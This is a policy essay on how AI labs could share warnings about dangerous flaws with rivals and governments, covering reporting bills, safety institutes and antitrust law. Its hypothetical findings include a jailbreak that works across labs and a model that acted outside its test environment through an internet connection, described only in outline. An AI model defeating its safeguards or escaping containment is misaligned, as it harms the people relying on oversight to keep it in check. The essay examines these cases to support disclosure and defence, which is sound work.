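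Independent auditors might notice a shared flaw sooner. The bill would require the very largest developers to hire a licensed organisation to assess their safety measures continuously, and an auditor with two such clients could see the same weakness at both. The auditor would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. For anything less serious, each client could insist on confidentiality, so the auditor might be unable to warn one client about a problem it had missed, even if the other had already solved it.

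Employees could also use the bill's reporting channel, because it accepts incident reports from members of the public. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill does nothing to stop a company from firing an employee who reports. The earlier draft it grew out of included whistleblower protections. The lack of protection matters most for finding C, which only insiders know about. Because the public channel is for incidents, an employee worried about a capability might also have to argue that it counts as one.

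### The revised summary of November

Trahan published a new summary of the bill on 19 November, but no revised text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The main change it reports is that the bill, as summarized in November, would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one does. The July text would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers, and Trahan's office named California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier safety laws as targets.

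That could decide whether anyone ever requires a government to forward warnings. If Congress passed the July version without such a duty, it might block any state law that added one. Under the November approach, California could require its Office of Emergency Services to alert exposed developers and argue that this made its law more protective.

The bill is unlikely to settle anything soon. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote on a combined package in December. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described the form of the Democrats' work on AI as unclear. Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins in January will have to start again.

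### Competing bills in Congress

Some of the other proposals would suit particular findings better. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about dangerous activity, including capabilities that could help with attacks on critical infrastructure or with biological weapons. Commerce would then learn of finding C without waiting for a quarterly summary. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* adds that Commerce would have to notify leaders in Congress of the most serious cases within 48 hours, and could share reports with intelligence agencies and law enforcement. The article doesn't mention any warning to other developers.

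The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order a slowdown or shutdown. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied. For the same reason, it would not cover finding B.

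Anthropic has privately given Congress a draft bill of its own. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a duty to report major incidents to the Commerce Department and a requirement that outside evaluators report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. The rules would bind Anthropic, but the company would also benefit from the draft's override of some state laws. A lab that thinks its rivals need warning doesn't have to wait for Congress to require it.

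### What the safety institutes have agreed to

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute get most of their access to unreleased models by agreement, so a company can limit how they use the results. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute in August 2024, it announced that it would have access to major new models before and after release. It planned to give each company feedback on possible safety improvements and to work closely with its British counterpart. The announcement set no deadline for reporting a danger and included no provision for telling one company about a weakness in another's model.

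| | US agreements of August 2024 | UK institute's testing |
|---|---|---|
| What the institute receives | Access to major new models before and after release | Access to some models before release |
| Who hears the results | The developer, with the UK institute as a partner | The developer; the institute also publishes some findings |
| Deadline for reporting a danger | None announced | None announced |
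| Duty to warn other developers | None announced | None announced |

An institute may be able to warn a second company without forwarding anything. Suppose CAISI learns from one lab about the jailbreak in finding A. If it has access to another lab's model, it can try the same type of attack on that model and report the result to the second lab as its own discovery. The second lab gets a warning that has been tested on its own product, and it need not learn where the idea came from. The first lab would have to agree to this use of its information, which it could do in one sentence of its report.

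The UK institute has already found vulnerabilities itself, including the universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. But it tests only the models of developers that have invited it in, so a small company that has no agreement with the institute would still depend on a public notice.

The White House has kept this cooperation voluntary. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a scheme under which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or approval. A month of early access could be enough to find a shared danger, but it creates no obligation to tell anyone about that danger.

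A bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) comes closer. It would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation and have it "support the exchange of information between non-governmental entities and Federal departments and agencies" to reduce risks. Under this wording, a lab could tell the centre about a flaw, and the centre or an agency could then tell another lab, though neither would be required to pass the warning on.

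### Time lost before the government hears

Reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers a problem, which may be long after the problem began. Australia's Medicare system was breached in June, but the breach was discovered in August and reported to the government on 10 September, at least ten days later. A 72-hour rule would have shortened the delay after discovery but not the weeks before it. Nor could such a rule have made OpenAI's staff recognise the early signs of the attack on Hugging Face.

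A clearinghouse then adds its own delay while officials check the report and find the right person at each exposed company. With finding C, the delay may be worthwhile, because a false alarm about a biological capability could send several labs searching for something that isn't there. With finding B, a lab could phone its main rivals on the first morning. If it instead used its full 72 hours and then waited two more days for the coordinator, other models would stay connected to the internet for five days.

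### Too few people to pass it on

A lab may reasonably doubt that an agency has the staff to act on its warning. CISA would be the natural agency to handle finding B, but it also helps secure hospitals, water systems and power grids. In November, Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants compulsory government testing, argued that Congress should check whether CISA has the people and money it needs, MeriTalk reported. Senate appropriators were also trying to protect its staffing.

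The coordinator described in the 2024 proposal would be cheap by government standards, but hiring for it would be harder than funding it. The office would need people who understand both AI testing and the danger in question, and the labs that send the reports can pay such people far more. A lab can do some of the office's work in advance by naming the companies it thinks are exposed, attaching a test they can run, and writing a short version of the warning that an official could forward without editing.

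### When the government wants to keep the secret

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because an agency may sincerely believe silence is safer. If officials classify a finding about biological weapons, they can't legally give the details to a rival's engineers without security clearance. They could write an unclassified version that gives the recipient a test to run and leaves out the method. But someone would have to decide that rivals need it, and officials who protect secrets are not usually rewarded for sharing them.

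A government may also want to exploit the danger. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before Microsoft learned of it. Microsoft released a fix that March. Hackers published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw the next month, and in May other attackers used it in WannaCry, which disabled computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. If the agency had told Microsoft years earlier, far fewer computers would have been open to the attack.

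A capability for cyberattacks would tempt officials in the same way. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would have the NSA review powerful models before release, for 30 days with a possible 30-day extension. The agency has expertise, and it could pass a warning on indirectly by recommending a safeguard to one developer after seeing that another needed it. But it also collects foreign intelligence, and might prefer that a useful weakness in a foreign developer's model went unfixed.

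Congress could reduce this conflict by placing the coordinator in a civilian agency and requiring it to release each warning by a set date, unless a named official gave written reasons for delay. A simpler protection is for the lab to warn its rivals itself as well as report to the government, unless the law forbids it, because an agency can't easily suppress a warning that several other companies already have.

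### Distrust of a particular government

Some labs will hesitate to report to government because of who is in office, or who soon will be. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, state attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and could sue developers that broke the reporting rules. After the Hugging Face attack, Republican attorneys general had already asked OpenAI to preserve documents. Democrats, who will run both houses of Congress from January, have promised to investigate AI companies. A lab's lawyers may therefore expect that someone looking for a case to bring will read any report, and they will draft it accordingly.

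The 2024 proposal recommended shielding companies from regulatory penalties for what they disclosed, similar to a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. The reporting section of the FRONTIER Act as introduced contains no such shield. It would be worth having a narrow one, which could protect a company from being punished for reporting but leave it responsible for the harm it caused.

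Companies abroad have further reasons for distrust. A Chinese developer is unlikely to report a dangerous capability to the US government, which may not want to tell Chinese developers about one either. The 2024 proposal suggested sharing with close intelligence allies, other affected governments or international bodies, but left the design of reporting systems in Britain and China to later research. So a US clearinghouse might not notify DeepSeek even when a flaw affected its open models.

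These doubts give a lab good reason to choose carefully what it reports and to whom, but they don't justify reporting nothing, because a government can do things that no competitor can, such as ordering an infrastructure operator to make a repair. A lab that distrusts its own government can still warn its rivals directly. If it does neither and blames politics, people may suspect that it didn't want to warn anyone.

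### A coordinator outside government

An independent body could avoid some of these problems. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for shared infrastructure to send reports of AI flaws to all the parties they might affect, as well as standard reports and legal protection for outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith. The shared infrastructure would suit finding A well. A researcher or a lab could send one report, and a neutral coordinator with technical staff could work out which other models to test.

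Computer security already has a clearinghouse in CERT/CC, a university centre that helps vendors coordinate repairs. It can contact companies in many countries, and they are probably readier to answer because it has no power to fine them. But it can pass on only what somebody tells it. The companies that knew about Meltdown and Spectre didn't tell CERT/CC before the public announcement, and an AI coordinator that relied on companies' goodwill could also be left uninformed.

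The Frontier Model Forum's members have already agreed on how to share information, but they also fund the Forum, and in May 2026 it was still only planning to share information with non-members. A coordinator that small developers could trust would need money from several sources, a published rule for deciding whom to warn, and a way to handle competitors' information without creating problems under competition law.

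Gottheimer has argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This is a serious objection for finding C, where checking the danger may require classified knowledge or a secure laboratory. It is much weaker for finding B, because nobody needs a clearance to tell a contractor's clients to disconnect a test environment from the internet.

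A lab that uses an independent coordinator should ask it the same questions it would ask an agency, because the rule on relying on an intermediary applies even to a well-meaning non-profit.

### Singapore's proposed pilot

National clearinghouses would still leave gaps between countries. On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot for reporting AI incidents. He was speaking at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission that the leaders of Finland and Norway had called. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, interested countries and other parties would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then explore how to exchange it securely. They could consider a wider system once they had seen what worked.

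Wong wanted the pilot to learn from near misses, including those that no existing law requires anyone to report. He also noted that governments and businesses find failures when they use AI models, but most safety information currently comes from developers. If a bank noticed, before any model had used the connection, that the test environment in finding B was connected to the internet, the pilot could give it somewhere to report the problem, which California's law would not.

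His model was aviation, where airlines and regulators study accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them. Much of that work is slow because investigators need time to establish causes. But a regulator that finds an urgent defect in a type of aircraft can act faster by ordering every operator under its authority to inspect or ground it. Wong's outline includes no such power, and a small voluntary pilot probably couldn't have it. Participants could still agree that each country would name an official to receive urgent warnings at any hour and pass them to its developers within a day.

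That would let a lab in California warn a developer in Asia or Europe that it had never dealt with, if both governments took part. Wong spoke of "parties" as well as countries, so companies might be able to join directly. The pilot was still a proposal, with no members or start date announced at the meeting. A lab that discovered a danger today would have to find that developer's contact address itself.

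## When does a warning between competitors break competition law?

A lab that has a rival's contact address may still hesitate to send a warning, because private dealings between competitors are suspect under competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. A cautious lawyer may tell the engineers to wait until someone has reviewed their message. In the United States, a purely technical warning about a flaw is unlikely to be illegal. The risk rises with what the labs discuss afterwards, especially if they talk about when they will release their models.

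### What US law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A court therefore looks first for an agreement. Two labs can make one without signing anything, for example by reaching an understanding by phone. If each lab independently decides to delay a model, they have not made an agreement, even if they act in the same week and for the same reason. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself support a claim of conspiracy.

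If there is an agreement, the court usually applies one of two tests. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains how they might apply to AI labs. Judges treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output, as illegal **per se**, so the companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. They judge most other agreements by the **rule of reason**, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The plaintiff must first show harm to competition. The companies then offer a justification, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have worked as well.

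Suppose a lab tells a rival about finding A, the jailbreak that works on several companies' models, and both labs repair their safeguards. A customer who sued would struggle at the first step, because both products are now safer and neither costs more. The customer's best argument would be that the labs had shared something the repair didn't require, such as a launch date.

Companies still have reason to be careful, because a successful plaintiff can collect three times the loss. The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring cases, so reassurance from one official doesn't remove the risk.

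### When exchanging information is itself unlawful

Companies can break the law by agreeing to exchange information, even if they never agree on prices. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), companies that accounted for about 90% of the cardboard boxes shipped from plants in the southeastern states told each other, when asked, the latest prices they had quoted to particular customers. The Supreme Court found the practice illegal because it had kept prices from falling as they otherwise would have.

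In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court let an employee go ahead with her claim that oil companies had held down pay by exchanging detailed salary data. The court considered how the market worked, how recent and specific the data were, and whether the public could see them. Publication counted in a company's favour, since workers and customers can use public data too.

A private briefing between frontier labs raises a competition concern because coordination is easier in a market with a few large competitors. Its content is much less of a concern, because a test for a jailbreak contains no prices, customers or sales plans, and a lab can't use it to work out how hard it needs to compete.

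Finding C, the unexpected biological capability, is harder to warn rivals about, because even a short description reveals that an unreleased model exists. Felstead notes that a competitor with access to a non-public model might infer commercially sensitive information from it. Rivals could do the same from a careless warning, so the sender should leave out the model's size, name and schedule.

### Four acts, from safest to riskiest

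| What the labs do | Is there an agreement? | How a court would probably treat it | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab publishes a warning | No | Section 1 doesn't apply without an agreement | Very low |
| One lab tells a rival about a flaw | Perhaps, to exchange information | Rule of reason | Low, if the message is technical |
| Two labs share their release plans | Perhaps; a court may infer one from what they do next | Rule of reason, or per se if they settled on dates | Substantial |
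| Two labs agree to delay a release | Yes | Possibly illegal per se | High |

A public statement can carry some risk if it contains an offer. The FTC has used its power over "unfair methods of competition" against companies that invited a rival to collude, even when the rival didn't accept. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic has written that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. A lab may have good reasons to take that position in public, but it should leave it out of a warning about a particular flaw.

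Warning rivals about a flaw can also lead to an unlawful boycott. With finding B, the contractor's faulty test environment, one lab can safely tell the contractor's other clients to disconnect the environment and check their records. But if the clients then agree to stop hiring the contractor, it could sue them for a group boycott, which courts sometimes treat as illegal per se. Each client should decide alone whether to keep using the contractor, and will have plenty of reason to leave without an agreement.

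Sharing release plans is riskier than sharing flaws because a rival learns how much time it has. A lab that learns its main competitor won't launch before March may delay its own launch until then, leaving customers to wait longer for both products. A court could ask why the labs exchanged dates even if neither had promised anything.

### How a warning can turn into an agreed pause

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a warning leads directly to a delay. As Felstead describes it, the scheme has five steps.

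1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and pauses work on similar models.
3. Other developers hear about the capability and pause their own work on similar models.
4. Developers study the capability and add precautions.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Only the first half of step three is a warning. Two labs could end up carrying out the second half without adopting the scheme. Imagine that on Monday a lab tells a rival about finding C and explains how to test for it. On Tuesday the rival replies that its next model may have the same skill, and asks whether the lab still plans to launch in the spring. On Wednesday the lab offers to wait six weeks if the rival will, and the rival accepts. The lab does nothing wrong on Monday, but by Wednesday the two have agreed to limit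 output. The lab could avoid this by answering on Tuesday that it will decide on its own when to launch.

Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of the four versions of the scheme that Alaga and Schuett considered. If every lab decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, the risk is low because the labs have no agreement. A contract to pause is the riskiest version, since a court might treat it as a plain limit on output. In a third version, each lab signs separately with the same outside auditor, which tells all of them to pause when one lab's model fails a test. This is easier to defend but still risky, because one company's failure stops another company's work. In the last version, a law requires the pause, so the companies are not conspiring when they comply.

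A pause is more dependable if the labs make firm commitments, check on one another and punish anyone who cheats, but doing so also makes it easier to prove that they had an agreement.

Labs that agree to pause may not be able to defend the agreement on the ground that it protects the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding and argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that judges might be more sympathetic to AI labs, because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. Relying on that possibility in court would still be risky.

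A lab that warns a rival about a flaw doesn't need this defence, because it hasn't asked anyone to compete less. Both companies can repair their models and keep competing for customers. Even a court that rejected safety as a reason for limiting competition could accept a safer product as a benefit of sharing information.

### The precedent from cybersecurity

Security teams at competing companies once had the same worry about sharing information on attacks. In April 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC tried to reassure them with a joint statement. As Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* recounts, the agencies acknowledged that lawyers had advised some companies against sharing, but did not think antitrust law should be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that threat information is usually technical and very different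 from prices or business plans.

The statement described how federal officials saw the law, so it couldn't stop a private plaintiff from suing. Congress went further 20 months later in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, private companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or help each other prevent or investigate a threat. The exemption probably legalized little. It mainly let a company's lawyer approve an exchange quickly.

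Some AI warnings may already fall under the Act. Finding B is the most likely to qualify, because it concerns an open connection and attacks on real computer systems. Finding A is doubtful, since a jailbreak defeats a model's safeguards but doesn't necessarily threaten anyone's network. Finding C almost certainly falls outside the Act because it is about biology. Felstead (2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*) sees "some merit" in applying the Act to research shared between frontier labs, but would prefer Congress to add AI explicitly.

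The Act is also close to expiring. It was due to end in September 2025, but Congress extended it to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that the House had passed a further extension, through 2035, as section 1706 of the annual defence bill. The Senate had not begun debating its version, because a vote to do so failed 50–46 in July. At the start of December the Act was still in force, but Congress had not settled the final defence bill. If the Act lapsed, companies would lose the exemption and have to rely on the ordinary rules again, though sharing information about cyber threats wouldn't automatically become illegal.

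### Withdrawn guidelines and a consultation

In December 2024 the Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, which they considered out of date. The guidelines had included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would normally not challenge, such as those between companies with no more than 20% of the market combined. For joint research, the agencies asked whether at least three other independent research efforts could take its place.

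The largest AI labs might not have qualified for either safety zone, so losing the zones may not have affected them. But the withdrawal also removed an official explanation of how the agencies would weigh a collaboration's benefits. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal and has since become the FTC's chair, may be open to writing a replacement.

By June 2026 the two agencies had opened a public consultation on new guidelines. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute were among those that asked for guidance on AI safety or security, according to Just Security. Even a page of guidance could help with warnings by listing what a lab may tell a rival (a flaw, a test, a repair) and what it should leave out (prices, customers, release dates).

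A lab can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter doesn't bind the department later, and it often takes months, so the procedure is too slow to help once a danger has appeared. But a group of labs could submit a standard warning form for review before they need to use it.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research more lasting protection. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. The Act applies to companies that carry out the research under a contract, so it would suit a standing arrangement better than an urgent phone call. It excludes agreements to limit output.

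### The Schiff-Banks bill, clause by clause

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced an antitrust exemption for AI. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would cover six kinds of risk, including AI that could substantially help someone make a chemical, biological or cyber weapon, AI that could disrupt critical infrastructure, AI that people can no longer properly oversee or shut down, and theft or copying of models by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

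Finding C clearly fits. Finding B probably does, because the model acted without permission outside the place meant to contain it. Finding A fits if the jailbreak unlocks help with weapons, but perhaps not if it only makes models produce insults.

The first part of the exemption covers **exchange of information**. Two or more companies could share information about a listed risk, or help each other with it, if they act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with that risk. The bill defines "exclusive" to allow an insubstantial part of the action to serve other purposes. The companies wouldn't need a contract, a membership or permission, so an engineer who discovered a risk could phone a rival the same morning. Small developers would get the same protection as large ones.

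The second part would let companies **agree to delay or limit** the training, testing or release of AI to reduce a listed risk. Before doing so, they would have to send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, describing the risk and the restriction. They wouldn't have to wait for an answer, and the bill sets no maximum length for the delay. President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to head the division on 21 July, and the post had been vacant since February, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

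The department would also have to withhold the notice from the public, and could use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction. A small developer or a customer might therefore never learn that the largest labs had agreed to hold back a product.

**Limits on use** apply to the recipient, which would lose the exemption if it used a warning for anything other than AI security or lacked reasonable internal controls to prevent other uses. A lab could meet the controls requirement by sending warnings to a security team that doesn't report to the product managers. The wording appears to protect the sender even if the recipient breaks these limits, which matters because the sender can't see how a rival handles the warning.

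If sued, the companies would bear the **burden of proof** and would have to show that they had more likely than not acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. This would protect the public from sham safety talks. But a lab might have to go through an expensive part of the lawsuit before a judge accepted its defence, so the bill wouldn't remove all of the lawyers' worries. A short, dated, technical message would be a lab's best evidence.

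The bill also lists excluded conduct: fixing prices, dividing markets, monopolising, boycotting, and exchanging information on prices or costs. The list limits only the first part of the exemption, which covers sharing information. It doesn't expressly limit agreed delays, although the public might need that protection more there. The exclusive-purpose requirement would still rule out a delay meant to raise prices, but a plaintiff who didn't know about the delay couldn't challenge it.

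The attorney general could ask a court to stop conduct that the exemption didn't cover. A court could also stop companies that had acted in good faith, if their plan was likely to increase the overall risk. For example, several labs might agree to keep a security tool from the public and so leave hospitals unable to find weaknesses in their own systems.

Congress could separate the part on exchanging information from the part on delays. The first would remove most of the legal doubt about warnings and give companies little room for abuse. The second would permit something that courts normally condemn, so it should have more safeguards, such as a time limit and eventual publication of the notice.

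### Is it in the defence bill?

Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier that year. It isn't clear whether the exemption was still in the bill in December, so a lab shouldn't plan on having it. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that lawmakers were still circulating possible additions to the final bill, mostly about chip exports to China. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, found that no new AI law had followed in the eleven weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down.

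### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that his company saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting to give the public more confidence in its safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The two positions are closer than they may sound, because Altman didn't claim that every form of coordination was already lawful, and a lab can do a great deal alone, such as letting in outside evaluators.

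Some evidence suggests that legal uncertainty deters cooperation. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often name their own lawyers' caution as a central reason why labs don't work together more. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been "fairly conservative" even about discussing how to recognise unauthorised copying of their models, and had not discussed how to counter it.

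This evidence comes from people who want the law changed. The article is by people who had drafted a similar proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill. Labs also have other reasons not to help a competitor, and citing legal risk is more comfortable than admitting them. Meserole's example is also a harder case than a warning, because countering copying might involve several companies refusing to serve the same customers. The same members have said publicly that they exchanged jailbreaks, so antitrust law evidently hasn't stopped them from sharing that kind of finding.

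Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, agrees with OpenAI and goes further. He argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. If he is right, official guidance might be enough for warnings between competitors.

Critics of the AI companies suspect that safety is a pretext. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown (a moat, in business, is whatever keeps competitors out). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also feared a waiver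 would strengthen the largest firms.

The charge that leading labs are shielding themselves from competition is strong against an agreed slowdown, which could let them decide together how much competition they face. It is much weaker against a warning, because a lab that tells a rival how to repair its model makes that rival stronger. The charge would apply again if the largest labs warned only one another, since smaller developers like Cohere would then have more dangerous products as well as fewer resources.

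Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos Preview model, is open to similar criticism. Anthropic gave trusted partners early access so that they could strengthen their defences, but did not give it to the partners' competitors. A company can generally choose its own customers, so the restriction is unlikely to break Section 1 if Anthropic decided on it alone. An agreement between several labs to restrict their models would be different. Contributors to Just Security favour allowing such agreements, to slow down copying by Chinese developers, but accept that one could resemble an illegal limit on output.

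Much of the argument is therefore about competitors agreeing to slow down. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether competitors who agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities need special protection. People could answer no and still think labs should warn each other about jailbreaks.

Amodei went beyond a waiver in a second essay, on 30 November, suggesting that Congress consider a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. He argued that only a legal mandate would ensure that everyone complied. A mandate would also solve the antitrust problem, since the labs would be obeying the law. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules more easily than startups.

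### The lawsuit against four labs

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, which reduced the value of the subscriptions. Stan (2026) noted in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all responded approvingly to the essay on the day it appeared.

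The plaintiffs also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs object to companies slowing their work together for safety, but not to a company doing so on its own.

The companies can point out that agreeing with an essay doesn't promise anything, and that the July statement asked governments to act. Under *Twombly*, the plaintiffs will need facts that suggest a real commitment, such as private messages about who would delay what. But the case shows that lawyers will compare labs' public remarks, looking for an offer and an acceptance.

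The plaintiffs' reported argument would not make it unlawful to tell a rival about a flaw. Anthropic's post of 30 July, for example, asked other labs to do more safety work and didn't ask them to sell less. A careful lab can keep warnings separate from arguments about the pace of development by having its security staff send the warnings and its executives make the arguments elsewhere.

Regular meetings under the voluntary White House Accord could make that separation hard to maintain. According to CNA, the signatories agreed in December to auditors and internal controls, which don't limit what anyone sells. If they agreed on launch dates at a later meeting, the presence of officials wouldn't make that agreement lawful, because antitrust exemptions generally have to come from Congress.

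### If the rival is in Europe

EU law is somewhat stricter about what counts as coordination. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, and a single exchange of commercial plans can be enough. A company that receives such plans and stays in the market may have to show that it didn't use them, so it should object at once and keep a record. Companies can defend an arrangement if it improves products, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate it. A technical warning to a European developer such as Mistral should carry little risk, for the same reasons as in the United States. But an American exemption wouldn't bind the European Commission, so labs that agreed to delay a release worldwide could still be fined by the Commission even if they were exempt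 in the United States.

### Does legal risk excuse silence?

Legal risk can justify a lab's refusal to share its release plans or promise a delay, as well as a short wait while a lawyer reads a draft warning. Legal risk doesn't excuse saying nothing, because a lab can publish a warning without making an agreement with anyone, and can report to the government without talking to a competitor.

A lab whose lawyers forbid private calls could respond to finding B by posting a notice the same day, naming the contractor and telling its clients to disconnect. The lab might have good reason not to publish finding C, but it could still report it to a safety institute. If the institute doesn't pass the warning on, the lab would have to contact its rivals itself. Its lawyers should then weigh a small risk of a lawsuit against the chance that a rival releases a model that can help someone make a biological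 weapon.

The lab can reduce the legal risk of the private message by sending information in one direction. If it asks only for confirmation of receipt, the rival reveals nothing about its own models or plans, so a court has less reason to find that the two exchanged information. If the rival replies with a question about launch dates, the lab can decline to answer and keep a copy of its refusal.

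Much of the legal review can happen in advance. A lab's lawyers could approve a template now that lists what security staff may and may not discuss, and agree to review anything unusual within a few hours. If a lab has known about this problem for years and still has no template, it can't fairly blame antitrust law when a warning about finding B waits a weekend for legal review.

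## Can the warning spread the danger it describes?

A warning that lawyers have approved can still contain details that help an attacker. The prompt that lets a rival's engineers confirm finding A, the jailbreak that works on several companies' models, also lets anyone else exploit it.

### Details, ideas and attention

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an **information hazard** as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the types he described matter most for a warning between labs.

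A **data hazard** comes from specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An **idea hazard** comes from a general idea, because a well-prepared person may be able to work out the details. An **attention hazard** comes from pointing to something already public. Someone who wants to do harm must search countless options for a good one, and a warning can shorten that search.

Finding A involves all three. The text of the jailbreak is data. The general approach that defeats the safeguards is an idea, and a skilled attacker could rebuild the text from it. Even a headline about several labs urgently repairing the same weakness draws attention to that weakness. So a lab that deletes the jailbreak text from its warning removes only the first hazard.

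Secrecy can also draw attention to a danger. Bostrom noted that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the idea is valuable. Outsiders began to work out Meltdown from changes to Linux, and they might similarly notice if five labs changed their biology filters in one week.

Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious information hazards are, and he thought it was often best to ignore them. A lab that wants to withhold a warning therefore needs to show more than the presence of an information hazard.

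### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to weigh how much publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. It helps attackers less if they would have learned the same thing anyway, or if they lack the skill and resources to use it. It helps defenders more if they didn't already know, if a good defence exists, and if that defence is easy to spread.

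A publication most helps attackers who can apply the knowledge in it but could not discover it on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into it depends on what is published. Ready-made code helps people with little skill, while a scientific insight helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves.

Disclosing a software flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers, because vendors can often patch it quickly and completely, and attackers may find it without help anyway. Flaws in mechanical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand in every building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

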